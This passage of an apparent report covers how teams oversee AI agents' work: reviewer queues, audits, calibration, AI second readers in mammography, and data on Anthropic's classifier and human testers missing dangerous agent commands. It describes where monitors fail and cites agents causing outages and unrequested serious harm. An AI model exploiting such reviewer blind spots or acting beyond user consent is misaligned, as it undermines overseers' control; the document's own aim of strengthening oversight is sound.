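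A simpler change, assigning each review to a named person, had a clearer effect. Meta's engineers often sent a change to a whole team without naming anyone, so each member could leave it to the others. In a test with 12,500 authors, the tool randomly picked one of its three best candidates and assigned the review to that person. Time in review fell by 11.6%, and reviewers did not spend less time looking at the code. The test did not measure defects, so it does not show whether naming a reviewer makes the review better.

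Meta's tool would need changes before it could assign reviewers to agents. Its strongest predictor of who would review a change was how long each candidate had spent looking at the author's earlier changes. If the tool treated an agent as the author, it would tend to keep sending that agent's work to the same people. A team that wants to rotate reviewers would have to remove that input or limit each person's share of an agent's changes.

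### Queues and Amazon's senior engineers

In Yu and colleagues' pull-request data, the typical wait for a review of an agent's work more than tripled during 2025. Second reviews lengthen the queue further.

A standard formula shows why a few extra reviews can cause a long delay. If changes reach a reviewer at irregular intervals and reviewing takes up a share u of that person's available time,

average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

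If reviews take ten minutes and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a change waits 40 minutes on average. If second reviews of colleagues' changes add a tenth to the reviewer's work, the reviewer is busy 88% of the time and the average wait rises to 73 minutes. A second review of every change would require 160% of the reviewer's available time, so the queue would keep growing. Real waits are longer because reviewers have other work, but they rise in the same way as reviewers approach full capacity.

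Amazon's response to a series of outages in March 2026 drew attention to this problem. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, and links the trouble to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had emailed staff about plans to introduce new safeguards at a weekly meeting. One would require more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

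Amazon told Fortune that the meeting was a regular operations review. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described the sign-off as already mandatory and quoted a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon disputed that AI was to blame. According to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, the company stood by an earlier statement that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools, but gave no data.

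The incidents alone don't show whether AI-assisted changes are riskier than others. If engineers use AI for 80% of their changes, those changes will cause about 80% of the incidents even if they are no riskier than the rest. To settle the question, Amazon would have to publish the number of incidents per thousand changes with and without AI, preferably for changes of similar size and importance.

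Senior sign-off may still be sensible for some changes. A senior engineer is more likely to know that a wiki page is out of date, and a reviewer who sees only the code may be unable to tell where the agent got its advice. Meneely and colleagues found that reviewers' security experience was associated with fewer vulnerabilities in Chromium. But senior engineers are few, and a rule requiring their sign-off on every AI-assisted change sends them many trivial ones. The rule may also make the junior engineer less careful, as second checks did in the chemical-plant experiments.

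### A second reviewer, a test or a smaller change

A team considering a second reviewer might get the same benefit by making changes smaller. We can roughly compare the two options using the figures for the missing discount, again assuming that the chance of finding it falls evenly from the first file to the fifth.

| | Share of such defects caught |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, all five files together | 48% |
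| Two reviewers, correlation of 0.4 between their misses | about 63% |
| One reviewer, each file reviewed separately | 61% |

Splitting the change would help almost as much as adding a second reviewer, without doubling the reading. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the reviewer comes fresh to each file. Someone who reviews all five in a row may be just as inattentive by the end. Position mattered much less for the missing "break", so splitting would help less with defects of that kind. Splitting can also hide a defect that is visible only when two files appear side by side, so an agent should divide its work into pieces that make sense separately.

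A test is a better use of effort than review when someone can state the right result in advance. For example, the defect that Fregnan and colleagues planted broke the rule that customers at membership level 2 get a 10% discount. A programmer could turn that rule into a test in a few minutes, and the test would then run on every later change, whereas a reviewer would have to notice the same mistake each time. If an agent writes both the code and the test, it may build the same misunderstanding into both, so a person should choose the important test cases.

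Telling the first reviewer what to look for may also help. In one experiment, a significant number of developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it after being warned it was there. A general reminder to consider security would probably help less, because reviewers would soon learn that most changes contain no such flaw.

A second reviewer is most useful when a mistake would be hard to undo and tests cannot cover everything that might go wrong. For example, when access rights change, a test can confirm that the right people get in but cannot try every way the wrong people might. The second reviewer should understand that kind of risk, and the tool should assign the review to a named person. If 30 of a team's 600 monthly pull requests need a second review, spending half an hour on each takes 15 hours a month, compared with 100 hours for a ten-minute second review of all 600.

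## Auditing past reviews and calibrating reviewers

Most teams can't afford to review every change twice, but any team can re-check a sample of past decisions. Although such an audit usually comes too late to prevent harm, the team can use it to estimate how often its reviewers approve faulty work.

The auditor has to re-examine the work as well as the log of verdicts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, points out that a record of acceptances and rejections looks the same whether the reviewer thought about each item or rubber-stamped it.

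### Running an audit

Software should pick the sample at random from the complete list of decisions, because people who choose which decisions to review tend to avoid the laborious ones. Radiologists who check each other's work often skip CT and MRI scans, which take longer to review, according to Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review*.

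The auditor then judges each item without seeing the original verdict, the comments or the reviewer's name. The sample should include some rejected items, because the auditor would know every verdict in advance if it contained only approvals. The rejected items also show how often reviewers reject sound work.

Auditors should have more time than the reviewers had. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends using ample time and resources to establish the right answers for past cases, then comparing them with what overseers catch under a normal workload. An auditor of pull requests could run the code, and an auditor of permission prompts could check what the command did to the files. But a mistake looks obvious to someone who knows how it turned out, so the auditor should first record a verdict based only on what the reviewer saw.

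When the auditor and the reviewer disagree, a third person should decide who was right. Suppose an auditor re-checks 149 approvals, of which three are wrong, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The auditor will raise about seven false alarms and find at most three real errors. A team that counted every disagreement as a reviewer's mistake could report an error rate more than three times the true one.

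The team then has to find out why each confirmed error happened. If the reviewer overlooked something on the screen, more training or shorter sessions may help. If the screen never showed the problem, the team should change the screen. If the written rules were unclear, someone should rewrite them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests other responses to declining performance, such as restricting where the team uses the agent or adding an automatic check. The team should also search for the same fault in approvals outside the sample.

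### How many approvals to re-check

If a share p of all approvals is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n approvals contains no wrong ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team needs

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

If 2% of approvals are wrong, the formula gives 148.3, so the auditor must re-check 149 approvals. The formula assumes that the auditor catches every error in the sample, which is optimistic because faults that one reviewer missed tend to be hard to see. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard faults, a second reviewer caught only 42% of the faults the first had missed. The last column of the table uses that figure.

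| Share of approvals that are wrong | Re-checks needed, auditor catches all | Re-checks needed, auditor catches 42% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 142 |
| 2% | 149 | 356 |
| 1% | 299 | 712 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 7,100 |

If a perfect auditor re-checks 149 approvals and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 2%. For a team that approves 500 items a month, that could still mean up to ten wrong approvals a month. At ten minutes each, the re-checks take about 25 hours.

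Random audits are a poor way to tell whether reviewers are getting better or worse. Detecting a rise in wrong approvals from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 re-checks in each period, by the formula used earlier for planted faults. Planting faults in live work takes far fewer items, but an audit can uncover kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

A change of auditor can also look like a change in the work. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that interviews job applicants, which three people scored between March and August 2026. Two of the scorers differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches. When the stricter one joined partway through, the average scores stopped rising. After adjusting for who did the scoring, the researchers found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. They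 could adjust for this only because the scorers' work overlapped, so a team that replaces its auditor should have the old and new auditors judge some of the same batches.

The size of the sample also determines how much an audit deters careless work. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves two changes a month, or twelve in six months. If the team audits 5% of approvals, there is a 54% chance that it audits none of the twelve. If it audits 20%, the chance is 7%.

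### Random and targeted samples

A team can find more errors per hour by auditing the approvals it has reason to doubt. Yu and colleagues propose "streak audits", in which someone inspects long unbroken runs of approvals by one reviewer, but they did not test the idea.

A long run of approvals is only weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose 10% of pull requests are faulty, and a reviewer catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. This reviewer has about a 9% chance of approving the next 20 pull requests in a row. A reviewer who catches only 35% of faults has about a 19% chance. With permission prompts, a long run is even weaker evidence, because a perfect reviewer will approve hundreds in a row if only one in a thousand is harmful. Approvals that took two seconds, or that allowed an irreversible action, may be better targets for an audit.

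Jason Itri and colleagues compared the two approaches in one hospital radiology department, examining a year of each, Radiology Business reports. Random review of nearly 1,700 cases found 44 minor discrepancies and nothing more serious. In the other system, radiologists submitted cases in which they had noticed an error. These 190 submissions included 94 significant errors and 36 major ones.

Targeted samples, however, cannot show how common errors are, because they miss any errors in the cases that nobody submitted. A team that uses both targeted and random samples should keep the results separate and calculate its error rate only from the random sample.

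The absence of significant errors in the 1,700 randomly selected cases is itself suspicious. If significant errors occurred in just 1% of cases and reviewers reported every one, the chance of finding none in that many cases would be less than one in ten million. Either the radiologists were extraordinarily accurate or the reviewers missed errors or didn't report them.

### Back-checking pollution auditors in Gujarat

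The strongest trial of auditing the checkers took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories with high pollution potential had to submit an annual report by an outside auditor, who visited three times a year to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so auditors had a reason to report what the factory wanted. An audit cost about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, less than a proper set of measurements would usually have cost, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

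The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four parts:

- A random draw decided which auditor each factory had to use.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the original visit.
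- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories under the old system. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of those factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

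Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points, compared with the repeat measurements. The new system reduced this overstatement by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully at the factories under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from better auditors moving to the new system.

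Six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others. The worst polluters accounted for nearly all of the reduction, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300.

The trial cannot show how much of this was due to the back-checks, because every factory in the new system got all of its parts at once. There were too few factories to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would work alone, because back-checks would give auditors little reason to be honest if factories could still hire whoever was most lenient.

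Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, hint at what mattered. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the existing trend, when their pay began to depend on accuracy. When the colleges started to visit factories under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked became more accurate there too, which suggests that the risk of a back-check made a difference by itself.

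The trial is also better evidence about dishonesty than about fading attention. Gujarat's auditors had a financial reason to report false readings, while most people who review agents don't want to approve a faulty change. But an auditor who fills in a plausible number without taking a measurement saves effort, just as a reviewer does by approving a change without reading it.

A team could copy most of these safeguards with few resources. The engineer who runs an agent should not choose its reviewer, and a reviewer's performance rating should not depend on how many changes get approved. Someone outside the team could re-check a random sample of approvals without notice.

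### Unreported disagreements in radiology

Radiologists have audited each other for more than twenty years, mostly through RADPEER, a scheme that the American College of Radiology introduced in 2002. It adds little work because, according to the American College of Radiology's *RADPEER*, a radiologist reading a new scan often compares it with an earlier one of the same patient anyway. The radiologist then scores a colleague's report on the earlier scan.

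A score of 1 means agreement, 2 means the colleague missed something difficult, and 3 means most radiologists would have got it right. A letter shows whether the error mattered for the patient's care. The reviewer can see the original report, so the check is not blind.

Reviewers in a RADPEER-based scheme at a hospital network in Philadelphia identified only five significant discrepancies in all of 2018 (Lee, Cohen and colleagues, 2021, *Transitioning to Peer Learning*).

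Outside reviewers find many more errors. *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) reports significant errors in 3% to 4% of studies, up to ten times the rate that RADPEER reviewers record. The paper comes from an organisation that has an interest in the result because it conducts such reviews, but other checks point the same way. Radiology Business reports that groups of radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital discussed more than 11,000 randomly selected scans and decided that 2.7% of the reports should change. In *“Concordance” Revisited*, panels of doctors re-read 119 trainees' reports that senior radiologists had marked as correct. A panel of abdominal radiologists found major disagreements in 13%, emergency doctors in 18% and internal medicine doctors in 5%. The differences between the panels show how much an error rate depends on who decides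 what counts as an error.

Reviewers had reasons to keep quiet, including fear of retribution, weak anonymity and the time it takes to document a discrepancy, according to Radiology Business. A radiologist who scores a colleague's report as a 3 may damage the record of someone they still have to work with, while scoring it as a 1 takes a moment and upsets nobody. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* reports that the scores also rarely identified poor performers. In *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (2020), Larson, Broder and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown that score-based review meaningfully affects radiologists' performance or measures it validly.

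Many departments have therefore switched to peer learning, which doesn't use scores. RSNA's *peer learning across the globe* describes a version in which a radiologist who notices an instructive case submits it to a colleague who leads the programme. The leader gives feedback to the person who read the scan and may present the case, without names, at a conference. People can also submit excellent work. Donnelly, Larson and colleagues (2018) advise departments to keep this learning separate from monitoring individual performance.

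After the Philadelphia network switched in 2019, its radiologists submitted 416 cases in a year. Comparing this with the previous five is misleading, because 146 of the new submissions praised a "great call" and the rest included minor errors, which the old count left out. Still, 17 of the 22 radiologists who answered a survey said the new system gave them more opportunities to learn. Some had worried that managers would use the larger number of reported errors against them, until the department head promised that the department would not calculate error rates for performance reviews.

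Peer learning now appears to be common. Sharpe, Tarrant and colleagues (2023), in *Current State of Peer Learning in Radiology*, found that 53% of respondents to a 2022 survey used it, but only 6% of the radiologists they contacted replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Almost 20,000 doctors still took part in RADPEER in 2024, according to the American College of Radiology's *Fiscal Year 2024 Top Accomplishments*, and the College plans to replace it with a program that combines both methods.

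The number of cases submitted for peer learning cannot give an error rate, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because people choose which cases to submit. A rise in submissions may mean that people are making more errors or reporting them more openly, so a team cannot use it to tell whether its reviewers still catch faults. None of these studies shows that radiologists miss less after a department adopts peer learning.

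Consequences made the Gujarat auditors more truthful but discouraged radiologists, who feared them, from reporting errors. This is probably because the Gujarat back-checkers came from separate colleges and lost nothing by reporting a false reading, whereas radiologists had to report their own colleagues. A team that wants audit results to count in appraisals should therefore use outside auditors. If colleagues audit each other, the team will probably learn more by keeping the results out of appraisals.

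### Bursts of frequent faults

Audits also show in which direction reviewers' standards have drifted. If reviewers approve too much, a calibration exercise can train them to flag more.

Caruso and colleagues describe the best-known method, which comes from laboratory experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007. Participants searched long series of images in which targets were rare, and they received no feedback on their answers. Between these series, they searched short bursts of images in which targets were common, and they received feedback after every image. The bursts made them more willing to report a target, and this effect lasted into the next series with rare targets.

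Caruso and colleagues explain that participants kept expecting targets because they got feedback only during the bursts and had no other way to judge how common targets were. Professional reviewers know that training sessions contain more faults than real work does, so the effect may be weaker or fade sooner for them.

Because the bursts also raise false alarms, a team should use them only when it can afford to hold up more sound work.

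Another group of researchers got a similar result by falsely telling participants that some of their correct "no target" answers had been misses. The participants then found more targets. A team should not deceive its reviewers this way, because they would distrust all feedback once they found out.

The laboratory results don't show how long the benefit lasts on the job. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study in which people judged images of skin lesions, also found that the frequency of disease and the feedback in one series affected decisions in the next. But the time between series was much shorter than the weeks or months between training sessions at work.

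### Test sets for mammogram readers

Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, a long-running calibration programme. Twice a year, they judge a set of 60 cases that includes normal images, harmless abnormalities and an unusually large number of difficult cancers, as Chen, James and colleagues (2023) explain in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*.

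Test sets measure a reader's performance much sooner than audits do. *Look how far we have come* notes that only about 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened in rich countries have cancer, and that an audit can take years to gather enough cases to judge one reader.

A test is worth taking only if its scores reflect performance in real work. In *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?*, Chen, James and colleagues compared 447 readers' test scores with three years of their screening results. The scores measured how well each reader could tell cancers from other cases. Readers who detected many cancers in practice scored higher, on average, than those who detected few cancers and recalled many healthy women.

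The link between test scores and real performance was weak for individual readers. In *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance*, Chen, Dong and colleagues sorted readers into four groups by their real cancer detection and recall rates. The published statistics imply that these groups account for only about 4% of the variation in test scores. The true link is probably stronger, because sorting people into four groups discards some information and luck affects the real results. They also cite an earlier regional study that found a strong correlation for cancer detection. Even so, a manager should treat a low score as a reason to look at someone's real work, not as proof that the work is poor.

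Like the laboratory session in the earlier mammogram study, the tests probably overstate how many cancers readers catch in daily practice.

It is less clear whether taking the tests improves readers' performance. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers before and after their first test. Those who caught more of the cancers in the test improved their detection rate in real screening more, with a correlation of 0.69. But readers who raised more false alarms in the test also improved more, so some may have detected more cancers only because they had begun to recall more women. Because all the readers took the test, the study also cannot show how much they would have improved without it.

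PERFORMS has also been used to correct the opposite error. In October 2021, when unnecessary recalls were increasing, the organisers offered an optional set of cases designed to teach readers which features they could safely ignore. Of the 409 readers who tried it, 317 also took the ordinary tests before and after, and they recalled significantly fewer cases in the later test. If that test contained easier cases, that alone could explain the fall. The comparison covers only test results, so it does not show that fewer healthy women were called back in actual screening.

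Nobody seems to have established how long such gains last. The PERFORMS programme tests readers every six months, but that interval is not a measurement of how quickly they forget.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Teams often judge a calibration exercise by how far reviewers agree. The simple percentage of agreement is misleading when nearly everything is fine, because two people who approve almost every item will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

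kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if two reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. In this table, two pairs of reviewers each judge 100 actions by an agent.

| | Ana and Ben | Carla and Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 90 | 90 |
| Only one of them flags | 8 | 2 |
| Both flag | 2 | 8 |
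| Observed agreement | 92% | 98% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 83.6% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.88 |

Ana and Ben each flag six actions. Two people who each flagged a random 6% would both approve 88.36% of the actions and both flag 0.36%, so they would agree on 88.7%. Ana and Ben agree on 92%, which is only slightly better, and they both flag two of the ten actions that either of them flags. Carla and Dev, who each flag nine, both flag eight of the ten that either of them flags.

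Carla and Dev may still be poor reviewers. Suppose 20 of the 100 actions were harmful, including every one that either reviewer flagged. Each caught nine and missed 11. They missed nearly the same ones, perhaps because they had the same training, so their kappa is high. A discussion in which everyone adopts the most senior person's view can raise kappa without improving anyone's accuracy. A calibration exercise therefore needs cases with known answers, so that the team can calculate hit rates and false alarm rates as well as agreement.

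Kappa also depends on how common faults are. If two reviewers each catch 70% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound items, and they make their errors independently, their kappa is 0.45 when half the items are faulty and 0.08 when 1% are. A team can therefore compare kappas only between sets with a similar share of faults.

Low agreement can show that reviewers lack a common standard, and scores that depend heavily on who gives them are a poor basis for judging a colleague. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 radiologists gave RADPEER scores to 25 cases in which an earlier reader had made a discrepant report. Their kappa was 0.11, and rose only to 0.20 when the researchers reduced the scale to two categories.

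There is little evidence on how much people agree about the actions of AI agents. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) estimates a kappa of 0.52 for agreement on whether an action is risky, but it used AI models to play different reviewers and says a study with real people is still needed.

### A calibration session for reviewers of agents

No published trial appears to have tested calibration sessions for people who oversee AI agents. A team could begin with an hour a month and about 40 short cases from its own work, such as confirmed audit errors, past incidents and planted faults. At least two people should agree on the right answer to each case beforehand, with enough time to check what the action did.

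About half the cases should be sound and ordinary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that reviewers who handle only rare anomalies may forget what an agent's normal behaviour looks like. Some of the sound cases should look alarming, such as a command that deletes a folder the agent created a minute earlier.

Each reviewer judges the cases alone, gives a short reason for each verdict and then sees the correct answer. The group spends the rest of the hour on cases where reviewers disagreed or most were wrong. If the written rules don't settle a case, the group changes the rules. The leader should ask junior reviewers to speak first so that they don't just repeat a senior colleague's view.

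| Part of the session | Evidence from other work | Tested on people overseeing agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent faults with immediate answers | More detections and more false alarms in laboratory searches | No |
| Sound cases that look suspicious | Fewer recalls in later PERFORMS tests, without a comparison group | No |
| Group discussion of errors | Radiologists say they learn from it, but no measured fall in errors | No |
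| Repeating the session every month | None in these studies | No |

The team can use its audit results to adjust the mix of cases. If reviewers miss too many faults, more of the cases should be faulty. If they delay too much sound work, more should be harmless actions that look dangerous.

Reviewers may score better in the next session because they have learned what the session's cases look like, without having improved at work. To check whether their work has improved, the team could randomly choose half its reviewers to attend this month and let the others attend later. It would then compare how many planted faults and how many sound items each half flags in normal work. As with the test of shift lengths, detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% would take about six weeks at 20 planted prompts a day, and the result would show only the average effect over that period. To find out whether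 the benefit fades after the first fortnight, the team would have to run the comparison with several groups in turn and combine their results.

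## Using an AI system as the second reviewer

The second reviewer does not have to be a person. An AI system can check an item in seconds and does not tire during a shift. The share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier blocked, for example, stayed the same however long a session lasted. A team can combine such a system with human reviewers in three main ways:

- The AI system replaces one of two reviewers, so every item still gets one human review.
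- The AI system decides which items get two human reviewers and which get one.
- The AI system checks everything first, and a person sees only what it flags.

Suppose a team has 1,000 items, 100 of them faulty. Each person misses 30% of faults, the AI system misses 10%, and each wrongly flags 5% of sound items. If their errors are independent and one reviewer's flag is enough, the arrangements compare as follows.

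| | Faults caught | Sound items flagged | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people review everything | 91 | 88 | 2,000 |
| AI replaces one of them | 97 | 88 | 1,000 |
| AI decides which items get two people | 89 | 47 | 1,135 |
| One person sees only what AI flags | 63 | 2 | 135 |

When a person sees only flagged items, the team catches fewer faults than the AI system would alone, because the person can dismiss a correct flag but never sees what the system missed. The person would probably do better than 70% here, since two-thirds of the flagged items are faulty. Even so, the team cannot catch more than 90 faults.

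### Trials in breast screening

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also used the system to help detect cancers. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

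*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for 105,915 women. The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
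| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, which implies that only about one mammogram in eight got two readers.

The trial ruled out a 20% rise in interval cancers, as it was designed to do. The apparent fall of 12% could be due to chance, since the data fit anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

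Most of the improvement in the hit rate came from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had found only 5.0 per 1,000, its lower rate of interval cancers would have raised the hit rate to only 76%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the expert panel takes as a sign of real benefit. The trial also cannot separate the effect of using AI to choose the number of readers from the effect of using it to help them detect cancers.

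Other studies are less favourable on average. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found practically the same detection and recall rates with AI as with two human readers.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German PRAIM study, in which two radiologists still read every mammogram but one or both could use AI software. The software tagged some mammograms as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist cleared one it had rated highly suspicious. The study compared 260,739 women whose radiologists used the software with 201,079 whose radiologists did not. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with it and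 38.3 without it.

These figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment, because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to another viewer for the rest. Before adjustment, the AI group had a smaller lead in cancers found (6.4 against 6.0) and a higher recall rate (44.5 against 38.4). More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. The study did not yet have data on interval cancers, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

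Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested AI as a replacement for the second reader. Using the records of 45,602 women from two London screening centres, they combined the original first reader's decisions with those of Google's AI system. Twenty-two readers then arbitrated in pairs, following each centre's normal rules. Screening with AI caught 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0% with two human readers. Both figures are low because the study also counted cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later. Screening correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women with AI and 96.5% without it.

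AI would have reduced human readings by 46%, after accounting for the mammograms the system could not handle. But it would also have increased arbitrations from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the centre that arbitrates every recall. A team that replaces a reviewer with AI can expect to spend part of the time it saves settling disagreements.

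A Spanish trial went further and let an AI system clear low-risk mammograms without a human reading them. According to the French Institut national du cancer, 31,301 women took part, and the researchers ran this method alongside ordinary double reading. Elías-Cabot and colleagues (2026) report that the workload fell by 62% for ordinary digital mammograms and 66% for tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional image. With ordinary mammograms, the AI method found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women but also recalled more women. With tomosynthesis, the detection and recall rates stayed about the same.

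More evidence should come from the British trial EDITH. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women.

### Whether readers defer to the AI system

Radiologists in PRAIM often rejected the AI system's alerts. An alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram clear, which was meant to limit automation bias. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their verdict after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody knew at the time of the study how many of the other 1,156 alerts were correct.

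An AI system's reassurance may influence readers more than its warnings do. PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. Among women whose mammograms the software rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 in 107,164 women in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). This is weak evidence that the tag led radiologists to miss cancers, because the cancer counts are small and radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the software.

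Groups of readers also seem to trust a colleague's warning more than a machine's. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, a panel discussed every mammogram that either a radiologist or an AI system had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the panel recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged by only the AI system. Of the women recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. About ten in every 1,000 women flagged by only the AI system were therefore diagnosed with cancer, compared with about five in every 1,000 flagged by only one radiologist. The panel may have dismissed some correct AI flags, but these figures can't show how many, because the most convincing AI flags may have been the ones it acted on.

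Warren and colleagues could count such dismissals because they knew which women later developed cancer. Their arbitrators correctly overruled the AI system for 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged, but they also overruled it for 93 women with cancer. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these cases. In 36 of those, the system had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had little reason to believe it.

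Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. They randomly varied whether second readers saw a first opinion from AI or from a radiologist, and whether they knew which it was. The second readers corrected the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not. They also dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI system. Their scepticism was partly justified, since the system raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. Because the sample had 95 cancers among only 220 women, the results are a poor guide to how often this would happen in routine screening.

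A team that reviews agents' work should have its software hide the AI reviewer's verdict, as it would a human colleague's, until the person has decided. When the AI reviewer flags a pull request, it should also identify the line and supply an input that makes the code fail, so the person can run the example instead of deciding how far to trust the system.

### What people add to Anthropic's classifier

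Anthropic reports how often 1,053 paid testers and its classifier stopped the same dangerous commands in a test. These figures can be used to calculate what human review adds to an AI check of an agent's actions.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0%. With the six that only people caught, the pair would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

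The testers caught 13.6% of commands overall. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught the same share of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 16. Chance alone would produce a shortfall as large as theirs less than 1% of the time, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. The testers' low hit rate matters more than this overlap, though, because even 16 extra catches would have raised the total to only 90.5%.

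The result comes from people who were busy with a coding study and approved mostly harmless prompts along the way. A trained reviewer who did nothing else, worked in short sessions and got feedback on planted faults might catch far more. In the earlier example of correlated misses, a second reviewer caught 42% of the faults that the first had missed. At that rate, a person would catch 49 of the 116 commands, bringing the total to 93.6%. At 70%, the total would be 96.7%. No published trial appears to have measured what share trained reviewers actually catch.

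It could also be lower than in the test. Someone who knows that a classifier has already allowed a command may check it less closely, as students did when they checked circuit boards that a robot had already inspected.

The classifier was also associated with less harm in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker because users chose which mode to work in and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

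Users can help most by clarifying what they meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from real sessions, its classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. The user can say at once whether they meant to allow that, whereas an outside reviewer may have to guess. A classifier could therefore prompt the user about a specific consequence whenever its verdict depends on consent, instead of requesting approval for every command.

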